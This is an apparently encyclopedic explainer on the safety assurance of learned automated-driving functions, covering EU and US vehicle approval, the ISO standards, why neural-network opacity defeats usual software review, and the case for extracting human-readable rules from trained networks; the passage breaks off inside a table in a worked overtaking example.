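# Safety assurance of learned driving functions and the extraction of rules from trained networks

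## Learned driving functions and how vehicles are approved

Safety assurance of learned driving functions means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that driving software trained on data is safe enough for public roads. A learned driving function is a part of that software whose behaviour comes from training. It may do one narrow task, such as detecting pedestrians in camera images, or almost all of the driving. No programmer wrote its logic, and rule extraction is one proposed remedy. Engineers derive human-readable statements, such as if-then rules or a decision tree, from the trained network and give them to the people who must judge it. How much such rules can help depends on where the vehicle uses networks and on what those people have to decide.

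### The driving task

Engineers commonly divide automated driving into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) follows this division. It is a survey for KI Wissen, a publicly funded German project on combining machine learning with existing knowledge. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. A pedestrian detector, for example, takes a camera image and returns a box around each person it finds, with a probability that the box contains a person. Some detectors do this in a single pass over the image. Others first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify each region, which is slower but usually more accurate. Perception also has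 to cover the road surface and the weather, because a car needs more distance to brake on a wet road.

Situation interpretation establishes what the detected objects mean for the vehicle and what they might do next. To show why this is hard, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, compare two scenes in which the perception system detects much the same free space ahead. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where the traffic rules allow the car to use the free space. The other is a street just after school has ended, with the school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left. Children may step out from between the parked cars, and driving at the legal speed limit may be too fast. Whether the day is a holiday also matters. Ullrich and colleagues judge that human drivers are still better at combining such cues.

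Planning uses the results to choose a route and then a trajectory, which is the vehicle's path and speeds for the next few seconds. Control converts the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the European Union's approval rules, calls all this real-time activity the dynamic driving task. The task ranges from steering corrections, which take milliseconds, to lane choice and overtaking, which take seconds. It excludes strategic decisions such as the choice of destination.

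### Neural networks and opacity

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f, so its output is a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b). This output is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a pedestrian detector, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces the coordinates and probabilities of the bounding boxes. To set the weights, engineers train the network by repeatedly running labelled example images through it, measuring how far its outputs are from the labels, and using an algorithm to shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Anyone who has the trained network's file can read every weight and record every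 activation for a given image, so "black box", the usual name for such models, is a little misleading. The network is opaque in the sense that people can inspect its weights without learning why it behaves as it does. For example, the file contains no explicit rule that a person half hidden behind a parked van still counts as a person, because whatever makes the network recognise that person is spread over a great many weights that also serve other purposes.

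### Modular systems and end-to-end models

Most automated vehicles described in the engineering literature are modular. Separate pieces of software handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and pass defined kinds of data to one another. Ullrich and colleagues, writing in January 2026, call this the predominant architecture and report that neural networks are spreading within the modules, first in object detection and tracking, and increasingly in predicting other road users and in planning. Developers adopt them because they are more accurate than the older methods. Ordinary cars already use networks to recognize traffic signs, but only to display the sign to a driver, who remains responsible. In a driverless vehicle, no person can correct a wrong output before the vehicle acts on it, so either the network must not err or another component must catch the error in time.

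Modularity helps with safety work. If the interfaces between modules are fixed, engineers can examine each module against its own specification and replace one without reassessing the whole vehicle. The same paper describes how this advantage is shrinking. A planner's choice depends on what other drivers will do, which depends partly on the planner's choice, so newer designs pass information in both directions. Some also use an analysis of the situation to direct what perception examines next. The loop as a whole can then produce bad driving even if every value that crosses an interface is permissible.

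An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor input into a planned path or control commands. In the late 1980s, ALVINN mapped images of the road to steering commands, and PilotNet later did the same with a modern network trained on human driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from these systems to the present. Copying human steering directly had two weaknesses. At a junction, the correct action for the same image can be a left turn, a right turn or neither, so researchers added the navigation command as an input. Also, once the vehicle drifted away from what the human drivers had done, it met situations that were rare in the training data, and its errors compounded.

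Later designs restore much of the old structure. UniAD, which the survey treats as a turning point, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction, planning and estimating which areas of the road are occupied. Its designers organised all of them around the final plan, because a separately built perception module may score well on detection while discarding information the planner needs. Guan and colleagues therefore count a model as end-to-end if its training centres on the driving output, even if it also computes object boxes or a map. The newest variants also predict how the scene will develop, or take in and produce language alongside the motion plan.

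A reviewer in 2026 may meet either a modular system or a single network. Guan and colleagues left out proprietary systems whose makers had published too little technical detail, so their history is better evidence about research than about the vehicles now on sale. It is therefore compatible with Ullrich and colleagues' description of present systems as mostly modular. The difference matters for review because a single network has no modules to validate one at a time, and Ullrich and colleagues expect concerns about safety and explainability to grow with such networks. They also hold that decision-making has to move away from decision trees and "if this, then that" structures to cope with the variety of real traffic. Rule extraction produces statements of that form, and if such rules are too coarse for driving, they may also be too coarse to describe a network that drives well.

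### The operational design domain and the safety case

The safety claim for an automated vehicle covers only its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A shuttle's domain might be the streets of one district, at up to 50 km/h, in daylight and without snow. Under the European Commission's regulation, the manufacturer sets the domain's boundaries, and the system must recognise when it is about to cross one and bring the vehicle to a safe stop at the boundary. Narrowing the domain can make a safety claim easier to defend, but a learned function's training data may not have covered everything that can happen inside the boundaries.

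A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a folder of test results, it states what each result is supposed to prove. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The diagram breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence.

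| Element | Shape | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: a claim to support | Rectangle | The detector finds pedestrians early enough for the vehicle to stop |
| Strategy: how the claim breaks down | Parallelogram | Argue separately for clear weather, rain and low sun |
| Solution: the evidence | Circle | Results on labelled images taken in rain |
| Context: the conditions of the claim | Box with rounded ends | City streets, up to 50 km/h, daylight, no snow |

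Someone who reviews such a diagram checks that the evidence is sound, for instance that nobody used the test images in training, and that the smaller claims, if all true, would establish the larger one. In the example they might not, because a detector could pass in clear weather, rain and low sun and still miss people in wheelchairs if the test images contained none. Extracted rules could serve as further evidence, but they would need their own evidence that they describe the network accurately.

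### Type approval and self-certification

The reviewer is anyone outside the development team who judges whether the function is safe enough. This can be an independent assessor, a government authority or a technical service, which is a testing organisation that acts for an authority. What reviewers receive, and when, depends on the legal system.

The European Union uses type approval, under which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. In its 2022 form, the European Commission's regulation covered driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and automated parking in set facilities. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended it. The manufacturer's documentation has three parts. The manufacturer submits a short information document with the application, and this becomes part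 of the approval. A fuller package describes the system's functions, components, software architecture and safety measures, and the authority uses it as the reference for its checks. The detailed hazard analyses and validation results, which may be trade secrets, stay with the manufacturer, who must open them for inspection, for example at its engineering site.

In the fuller package, the manufacturer must list every input variable and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. This takes a page of text for a conventional speed controller, but the inputs to a network that takes camera images are pixels, and no one could usefully describe the effect of a single pixel.

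The authority or its technical service then carries out spot checks to see whether the safety argument is understandable and logical and whether the manufacturer built what the documents describe. Its staff choose functions to test on a track, observe the vehicle in real traffic, and simulate faults in individual components. The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes by which it handles safety from design to decommissioning, and must renew it at least every three years. Finally, the authority decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the vehicle to enter service. A risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. After approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

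The United States relies on self-certification. Manufacturers declare that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards on a label attached to it, usually at the driver's door. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not issue approvals. Each year it selects vehicles at random, buys them from dealers, and pays independent laboratories to test them. An apparent failure leads to an investigation and possibly a recall. The United States Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) prohibits anyone from issuing the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, they have reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect.

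Because of this difference, a European authority could study extracted rules before the first sale. In the United States, the first outside reader might be an assessor the manufacturer chose to hire, or an investigator after something had gone wrong.

The two systems have recently moved closer. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The text for countries with type approval is UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The United States belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) presented a draft regulation under it that would require manufacturers to submit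 a valid safety case. Countries in that agreement must still adopt such a regulation into their own law, in whole or in part, or give written notice of why they cannot.

### Three standards

Laws of this kind leave much of the engineering method to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software bug, although some of its methods depend on a design that engineers can trace from requirement to code. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such a fault because a function is inadequate, such as when a detector with working hardware and bug-free code misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary standard from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and adapts the other two standards to components whose behaviour comes from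 training data.

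## Why opacity defeats the usual safety review

ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that programmers write a vehicle's software and that other people can read it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reduces the software part of the standard to the principle that sufficiently rigorous development lowers the remaining risk of software failure to an acceptable level. The rigour required depends on the function's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which runs from A to D. Engineers set the level according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation comes up and how easily a driver could control it. Part 6 of the standard lists 83 software methods and how strongly each is recommended at each level.

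In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki went through the 2011 edition requirement by requirement and judged what would still work for a trained network. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reported in *Safely Entering the Deep* on six workshops where Swedish researchers and engineers, some from Volvo, discussed the same mismatch. Their running example was a camera-based animal detector. Both works came out six years before ISO/PAS 8800 and are now dated, but the methods they discuss are still the usual ones for written code.

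### Five review methods

For contrast with a pedestrian detector, suppose a small hand-written function applies the brakes when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away and the vehicle is moving faster than 5 km/h.

Requirements traceability links each safety requirement to a part of the design, then to lines of code and to tests. A reviewer can trace the braking requirement to one comparison in the source code, or start from any line and look for the requirement behind it. A line without a requirement may indicate unintended behaviour. For the detector, the links stop at the network as a whole. Nobody can point to the weights that handle people in wheelchairs, so nobody can check that the network has learned anything about them, or that it has learned nothing it should not have. The workshop participants were unsure even whether a network counts as a single software unit or a larger component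 under the standard.

Design and code inspection depends on reading. In a walk-through, for example, colleagues follow the program step by step and may notice a mistake that no test triggers, such as a wrong sign in a branch that runs only after a sensor fails. Many of the standard's coding rules are meant to make this reading easier, including naming conventions, low complexity and limited use of pointers. The program that runs a neural network can follow all of these rules and be no easier to judge, because what the network has learned is in its weights. Borg and colleagues noted in 2018 that a modern network might have hundreds of millions of weights. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that inspection requires a readable model. They add, in favour of extraction, that if people could read a pedestrian detector's logic, they could spot bad reasoning without a specification to compare it with,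 since everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

Unit testing runs one piece of software on chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification. Testers use boundary values, such as 4.9 and 5.1 km/h, and equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the software should treat alike. A few tests of the braking function can cover many inputs, because testers can see in the code that 60 km/h and 61 km/h take the same path. Testers can also group images for a network, for example as "pedestrians in rain", but nothing guarantees that the network treats two images in that group alike, so a pass on one is weak evidence about the other.

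Failed tests are also harder to deal with. Under ISO 26262, every test failure is serious at every integrity level, because programmers can remove any software error they know about. A detector almost always fails on some test images, and retraining may fix those failures while causing others. The Swedish participants wondered whether they could treat misclassifications as hardware failures, for which the standard has target rates. The analogy is poor because random hardware failures occur in individual vehicles, whereas a network with fixed weights makes the same mistake on the same image in every car that uses it.

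Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, which helps expose functions that no requirement led anyone to test. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Modified condition/decision coverage is stricter and requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The braking function needs three such tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one condition false. A typical image network performs the same arithmetic on every picture, so a single picture can execute every line, and full coverage means very little. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of units that become active on at least one test input. But it is hard to say what activating a unit achieves, because a unit often represents nothing that anyone can name, whereas a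 branch in a program represents a decision that somebody made. The workshops did not settle how much coverage is enough. The original metrics do work on decision trees, as Salay and Czarnecki point out. This is one reason to extract a tree from a network, although the metrics would then measure coverage of the tree, not the network.

Static analysis examines code without running it. Tools trace the possible order of statements and the flow of values between variables, and they report faults such as a division by zero or a variable that is read before it is set. They work well on the program that runs a network, but a clean result is no evidence that the network recognises children. The nearest equivalent for the weights is a property check, in which a solver tries to prove that a stated relation between inputs and outputs always holds. Somebody must first state that relation, and for camera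 images this again requires defining a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki also consider translating a network into an equivalent form that existing tools can analyse, and they cite work that extracts automata, which are machines with states and transitions, from one type of network. Humans would not need to be able to read the translation, but it would have to preserve the network's behaviour exactly.

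### How much of the standard survives

Salay and Czarnecki also quantified the loss. At each integrity level, they gave a method a weight R of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if the standard highly recommends it. They set C to 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. The weighted share of methods that remain usable is S = ΣCR / ΣR, which they averaged over the four levels.

| Situation | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
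|---|---|---|
| Readable model, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Unreadable model, specification available | 26% | 97% |

Opacity rules out about three quarters of the verification methods (reading, analysis and proof) but almost none of the testing methods, while a missing specification rules out about half of each. A neural pedestrian detector is opaque and also lacks a specification, a combination the calculation does not cover. A method for checking it would have to be usable in both rows of the table, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods remain. Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they count every method a team can apply, and the tests on rainy images show that an applicable method can still be weak. The two researchers also relied on their own judgement about which methods remain usable.

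In 2017 Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners, including 20 from the automotive industry and 14 from aerospace. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisation saw verifying and validating machine learning as particularly challenging, and only ten believed their organisation was well prepared for it. The respondents came from the project's own network and LinkedIn groups, so they were an interested group and may not represent the industry.

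The mismatch does not by itself justify extraction. Borg and colleagues documented it but recommended simulation and a "safety cage", a monitor that switches control to conventional software when the input looks unfamiliar. They explicitly preferred this approach to techniques that focus on the inside of the network.

### Opacity, the missing specification and the open road

Much of what makes a learned driving function hard to review would remain even if everyone could read it. For example, nobody can completely describe what a pedestrian looks like. In Salay and Czarnecki's attempt, an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description leaves out someone in a wheelchair or someone whose head is behind a sign. Requiring only that the object be under eight feet tall includes nearly every pedestrian,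 but also most other things on the street. Terms such as "leg" and "torso" are also about as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

This difficulty is why engineers train detectors on examples. But examples cannot replace a specification, which covers every possible input, including those nobody has collected. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose partial specifications. One kind is an invariance, which requires the detector to give the same answer after a certain change to the image, such as shifting the scene by one pixel or adding snow.

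The open environment is a separate difficulty from opacity, though people easily confuse the two. Public roads produce more combinations of people, vehicles, weather and layout than anyone can list or test, including some that designers will not foresee. In the survey by Borg and colleagues, respondents' ratings of opacity and the open environment as challenges had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical ordering. The researchers took this as a sign that the two issues are closely connected in large networks.

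Opacity, incomplete specification and unforeseen situations do not always occur together. A network trained to reproduce a known formula for braking distance is opaque, but it has a complete specification, so engineers can compare its outputs with the formula. A hand-written pedestrian detector would be readable but still have no complete specification. And a short, precise rule for overtaking can be applied in a situation on the road that its author never imagined.

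Rule extraction is a response to opacity. It can help a little with the missing specification, because a reviewer who sees the rule "if the object is upright and moving, it is a pedestrian" will think of people who are sitting or standing still. But the rule only describes what the network does, so people still have to decide what it should do. Extraction helps least with the open environment. Accurate rules might let a reviewer work out how the vehicle would respond to a child running out from behind a bus, but only if the reviewer thinks of that case, and the rules don't show how often it happens.

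### Kinds of opacity

Opacity has several sources, and rule extraction does not address all of them. Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms in a 2016 article in *Big Data & Society*. According to the website DataEthics.eu, two of these are technical illiteracy and intentional secrecy by companies or states. The third comes from machine learning itself, whose models are too large and too unlike human reasoning for even a trained reader with full access to follow.

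All three kinds of opacity can affect the review of a vehicle. A manufacturer may keep the network and its test results confidential. The reviewer then needs a right of access, and extracted rules are useful only if the manufacturer hands them over. A reviewer with full access may lack the training to use it. None of the 49 practitioners in the Swedish survey considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight had no knowledge of it. Drivers have even less information. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, a 2026 interview study of 16 people in the United States who drive semi-autonomous cars, found that these drivers build their own theories of why the car acts as it does. Training and readable rules can both reduce this kind of opacity. The opacity of the model itself would remain even if the manufacturer opened its files to an expert, and extraction is meant to reduce this third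 kind.

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) extends the scheme to behaviour that emerges when a vehicle interacts with an open, physical environment, and uses it to analyse the European approval rules. Suppose a driverless shuttle always stops for cyclists who come close, and local cyclists gradually learn to cut in front of it. The resulting traffic jam is not represented in the shuttle's weights, so extracting rules from them would not reveal it. This problem arises mostly from the open environment, discussed earlier, but Eriksson's extension is a useful reminder that a full account of the network would not cover everything that happens when the vehicle is on the road.

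### A detector that passes for the wrong reason

An invented example shows how a fault can get through every step of the usual review. A company trains a pedestrian detector on footage from a city centre where almost everyone uses zebra crossings. White stripes predict pedestrians well in this footage, so training strengthens the weights that respond to them. The trained network gives a high score to a person on a crossing and a much lower score to the same person stepping out between parked cars.

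For the test, the company uses 1,000 other pedestrians from the same footage. The detector finds 950 of the 960 who are on or near a crossing and 20 of the 40 who are not, which is 97% overall and above the 95% target. The company then starts a service in a residential district that is within the approved operational design domain, but where half of all pedestrians cross the road away from crossings. If the detection rate for each group stays the same, the detector finds only about 74% of pedestrians there.

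| Review step | What the reviewer finds | Why the fault stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Links from the requirement to the network and its test results | No link leads to the reliance on stripes |
| Inspection | Tidy code that loads and runs the network | The reliance is in the weights |
| Unit testing | 97% of pedestrians found | The test images have the same bias as the training images |
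| Structural coverage | Every line executed and most units active | Active units are no evidence of sound reasons |
| Static analysis | No coding faults | The arithmetic is correct |

Separate results for pedestrians on and off crossings would reveal the problem, but someone has to suspect it before they think to split the results this way. Salay and Czarnecki proposed two additional requirements to address this kind of fault. The first is an analysis showing that every feature the model uses is causally related to its output. They give the average pixel value of the image as an example of an unacceptable feature, however well it correlates with the presence of pedestrians. The second is an analysis of why each test passed or failed, since they regard a pass for the wrong reason as a form of unintended functionality. They suggest using tools such as LIME, which estimates how much each feature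 contributed to a single prediction, and having an expert judge whether those features were relevant.

Extraction is meant to produce a more general statement, such as "if there is an upright shape and there are stripes on the road, report a pedestrian". Any reviewer would object to this rule, and engineers could then check it by editing the stripes out of some images and seeing whether the detections disappear. The rule is useful here mainly for deciding what to test. However, an extraction method can produce this rule only if it can express "stripes", which it may be unable to do when the network's inputs are pixels.

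### Explainability in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the industry's main attempt to fill the gap that these two works described. According to its published scope, it describes safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing safety claim. It focuses on machine learning in general, not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a team must first decide which parts of its system ISO 26262 still covers, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models. For those parts, the emphasis moves from the implementation to data and tooling, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). This would have helped with the crossing detector, because an audit of where pedestrians stood in the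 data could have exposed the bias without anyone looking at the weights.

*Output Type Before Quality*, by four NVIDIA employees (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), places explainability among the safety-related properties in Annex D of the document. It finds the binding demands elsewhere, in clauses that require a safety analysis to identify the AI system's errors, faults and functional insufficiencies. The document describes these as links in a causal chain. In the crossing example, a pedestrian away from any crossing is the triggering condition, the reliance on stripes is the insufficiency, and the missed detection is the error that spreads to the rest of the vehicle. The document lists techniques that could help with this analysis, including counterfactual analysis, which examines how the output would change if the input were different. On this reading, a developer must find the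 weaknesses but can choose how, and does not have to give reviewers a readable version of the network.

Explainability can still become an obligation within a particular project. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements from several inputs, including AI safety properties. A developer who writes explainability into the requirements then has to meet it. Sources disagree somewhat about whether the document goes further. *A Task-Agnostic Algebraic Integrity Metric for Event-Camera Streams* (2026) refers to "explainability requirements" in clause 6.3 and argues that a correlation coefficient calculated from sensor data satisfies them by construction. If so, a simple formula is enough, and the clause would not oblige anyone to extract rules from a network. The text may also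 change, since ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

Priyadershi and colleagues argue that many popular explanation methods produce the wrong kind of evidence for the safety analysis. They derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800 and three other publications and scored six types of method against them. SHAP, a widely used method, ranks input features by their contribution to a prediction, but even an accurate ranking contains no path from cause to effect. Structural causal models, which are diagrams of causes and effects with estimated strengths, were the only type to fail none of the criteria. This result depends on a strict reading of "cause", under which the evidence must show what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable. The researchers acknowledge that other readings would be more neutral between methods. They also did the scoring themselves.

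Their trial on a driving model also shows that a causal explanation can have the right form but the wrong content. They disturbed the images in 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, for example by adding fog or brightness. All seven disturbances had measurable effects, but with the strictest statistical threshold, the fitted causal model contained a path to the vehicle's trajectory from only three. In one clip, a change in brightness moved the planned trajectory by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, yet the attribution method SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes.

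Rule extraction was not among the six types scored. A rule such as "if there are stripes, report a pedestrian" implies cause and effect, but its value as evidence depends on how engineers obtained it. If they removed the stripes from the images and the detections disappeared, they have evidence that the stripes caused the detections. If they fitted the rule to a record of the network's past outputs, they know only that stripes and detections tended to occur together.

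## The case for giving reviewers extracted rules

Test results show a reviewer only how a network behaved on the inputs tested. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, argue that this is not enough for a network that processes camera images, because the space of possible inputs is too complex. They want the safety case to also include evidence about the inside of the network, showing that it "uses essential concepts" and "applies sensible reasoning". Extracted rules are one source of that evidence.

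Both researchers worked at Continental, a large German car supplier, and others in the industry had voiced the same doubt. Kuwajima, who worked at DENSO, a Japanese maker of car parts, wrote with Tanaka in *Network Analysis for Explanation* (2017) that performance is "not a sufficient condition" for safety-critical systems such as automated driving. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* follows a widely accepted defence standard in separating arguments based on testing from analytical arguments, and notes that those based on testing are easier to produce. Analytical arguments are based on how the software works, and the opacity of neural networks prevents most of them. People who favour extraction hope to make such arguments possible again.

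### What testing takes for granted

Testing ordinary software relies on assumptions that engineers rarely have to state. Schwalbe's doctoral dissertation, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), lists four that neural networks undermine. One is that the function does not behave chaotically, an assumption on which equivalence classes also depend. But a network's output can change drastically after a change to the image that no human would notice.

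Testers also assume that they know every factor that influences the result. This assumption failed for the detector that relied on zebra crossings. Schwalbe gives the example of a detector that relies on street lamps, because pedestrians often wait beside them, and so may miss people at crossings without lamps.

The other two assumptions are that developers can make the function consistent with what experts already know, and that someone can describe the inputs well enough to cover them with tests. Even a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take more than 10^16,000 forms. Almost all are noise that no camera would record, but nobody has defined what separates the noise from realistic street scenes, so testers cannot say what share of the realistic scenes they have covered.

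### An argument tree for a neural network

Schwalbe and Schels set out their template in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top-level claim is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. Further down, the template separates how engineers developed the network from the properties of the finished product. For the product, the developer has to argue that systematic faults in the network are improbable, and that the system prevents, detects or mitigates those that remain.

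The template concentrates on the claim that faults are improbable, and supports it in three ways. The network performs safely on a representative test set, it withstands small disturbances of the input, and it uses correct concepts and relations. Each corresponds to a way in which networks fail: training data that does not represent the real world, instability, and a wrong internal representation or logic. The claim about concepts and relations then divides further:

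| Claim | Evidence in the template | Possible result for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses essential concepts | Analysis of its internal activity and of the image regions that influence it | Activity in one layer differs reliably between images with and without a head |
| It applies sensible reasoning: it includes domain knowledge | Formal verification, or training that enforces given rules | Detection does not depend on the colour of a person's clothes |
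| It applies sensible reasoning: the extracted rules are sensible | Local and global rule extraction | An expert reads the rules and finds none that depends on street lamps |

"Sensible" here means beneficial or necessary for the function in the judgement of experts. For example, a network that classifies speed-limit signs has to tell digits apart. The template treats concepts and reasoning separately because a network can have the right concepts but combine them badly. Schwalbe's dissertation gives the example of a detector that recognises body parts but ignores their arrangement and number. It might draw a single box around two people, even though their body parts are not connected and four legs suggest more than one person.

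Local extraction produces rules that explain the network's decisions on one input or a small group of inputs, while global extraction produces rules for the whole network. Local rules can help a reviewer judge whether the detector passed a particular test for a good reason, which Salay and Czarnecki also wanted to know. But a local rule about one crossing cannot support the tree's general claim that the detector never relies on lamps. That claim needs global rules or a very large number of local ones.

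Schwalbe and Schels themselves doubted whether engineers could obtain global rules. In a survey from the same month, reprinted in Schwalbe's dissertation, they wrote that global extraction methods such as validity interval analysis cannot cope with the complexity of current networks. Their template therefore includes a place for evidence they did not yet know how to supply. In the dissertation, Schwalbe reports a partial solution, extracting rules over concepts found inside the network instead of over pixels.

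They also present extraction as one of two ways to assess the network's reasoning. The other is to write down rules that experts already accept and check whether the network complies. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a set of slides, gives "a head implies a person" as such a rule. Checking accepted rules is often easier than extraction, so a reviewer could ask why extraction is needed as well.

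The best reason to give reviewers extracted rules is that experts can check a network only against the rules they think to write down. A detector could fully comply with the rule about heads and still depend on street lamps, because nobody wrote a rule about lamps. Schwalbe's dissertation therefore separates verification against knowledge that experts stated in advance from validation of the logic that the network learned by itself, and holds that only manual inspection can provide evidence for validation. It also replaces the claim "extracted rules sensible" with the more demanding claim that the extractable rules are correct.

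Like Salay and Czarnecki, Schwalbe concludes in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) that safety assessment needs a readable view of the network's internals. This view is usually a picture that highlights influential pixels. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid consider such pictures too limited for an audit and use logical rules instead (*Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, 2021). For example, a picture can mark the eyes and nose as important for recognising a face, but it cannot express that the eyes must be above the nose.

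### Rules in the safety file

Tewodros Beyene and Amit Sahu, of the Bavarian research institute fortiss, made the most direct proposal in 2020. Industrial standards require developers of critical systems to provide safety assurance, so developers of neural networks need ways to create evidence. Beyene and Sahu proposed that developers extract rules from the network and cite them as evidence in a safety case, in the same way as a test report. They illustrated the idea with a network that reads handwritten digits, but did not show that such evidence would satisfy anyone who had to approve a vehicle.

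*Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving* (Beyene and Sahu, 2022) divides the problem in two. Developers need efficient ways to analyse a network and something to hand over that gives other people confidence in it. Logical rules could meet both needs, because a computer can reason with them and they specify the network for the people who certify it.

Such a document could fill two of the gaps described earlier. A European manufacturer has to describe how each input variable affects the system's behaviour, and a set of rules is one of the few forms this description could take for a network. The rules could also extend the traceability links that now stop at the whole network. Engineers could link a requirement about people in wheelchairs to the rules that refer to wheels or a seated posture, and link those rules to tests. Markus Borg, the first author of the Swedish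 workshop study, called complete traceability the backbone of a safety case in an essay for the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019). Although he had favoured a safety cage, he suggested that external assessors of systems based on machine learning would replace the motto "Safety first!" with "Explainability first!"

Wörmann and colleagues give a broader set of reasons in their survey for KI Wissen, a German project funded by the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action. The group includes researchers from Bosch, Continental and Valeo as well as from universities and research institutes. They start with a shortage of data. Recordings of critical situations are expensive, and some would be unethical to make, such as a staged near-collision with a child. A network may therefore have learned little about the situations that matter most,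 and a test set drawn from the same recordings will contain few of them. If people can see which patterns the network has learned, they can look for weaknesses without waiting for a recording that triggers them.

The survey also recommends extraction to developers, who could find a bad rule months before an outside reviewer would and retrain the network. It says a trained network may already follow patterns that resemble existing knowledge, such as traffic law or physics. Extraction would let people check this by putting the learned patterns in a form similar to that of the existing knowledge.

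Extraction also need not make the vehicle drive worse. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, describes three routes to interpretability: examining a network's intermediate layers, finding the pixels that influenced a decision, and approximating the network with a readable proxy. The third route leaves the original network in the car with its performance unchanged, but people then study an approximation rather than the software that drives.

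Support for extraction is narrower than this list of publications suggests, because many of the arguments come from one fairly small, mostly German group of researchers. Schwalbe co-wrote the KI Wissen survey, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* and the paper with Rabold. Researchers from fortiss, where Beyene and Sahu worked, also contributed to the KI Wissen survey. The group's agreement is therefore weak evidence that reviewers in general would find the rules useful, though its arguments may still be right.

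### Crossing a solid line

The KI Wissen survey gives a worked example of what a reviewer might receive. A stationary vehicle partly blocks a car's lane, and a solid line that the car normally may not cross separates the lane from oncoming traffic. As the survey words the law, an exception applies if "it is not foreseeable when the obstacle F will disappear", where F is the stationary vehicle. The car has to recognise that the exception applies before it plans a path.

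In the example network, the lower parts detect lane markings and other vehicles, and the top layers use these results to classify the situation. Engineers would extract rules only from the top layers, whose inputs have names that people understand. In plain words, one rule given in the survey classifies the situation as an exception in which the car may overtake if the line on the car's left is solid, the vehicle ahead is standing still and is more than three metres to the right of that line, and all oncoming vehicles are already behind the car.

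Wörmann and colleagues write that this rule set "is expected to be extracted". They devised it to show what extraction could deliver and did not obtain it from a trained network. Its flaws show how a review might go, but they are not evidence about any real driving function.

A reviewer would first compare the rule with the law. The legal exception depends on whether anyone can foresee when the obstacle will go away, whereas the rule tests only whether the obstacle's speed is zero. This difference matters in ordinary traffic. In the following invented cases, the rule's other three conditions are true.

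| Vehicle ahead | Result of the rule | Result under the survey's wording of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry with a broken axle | Exception | Exception, since nobody knows when it will move |
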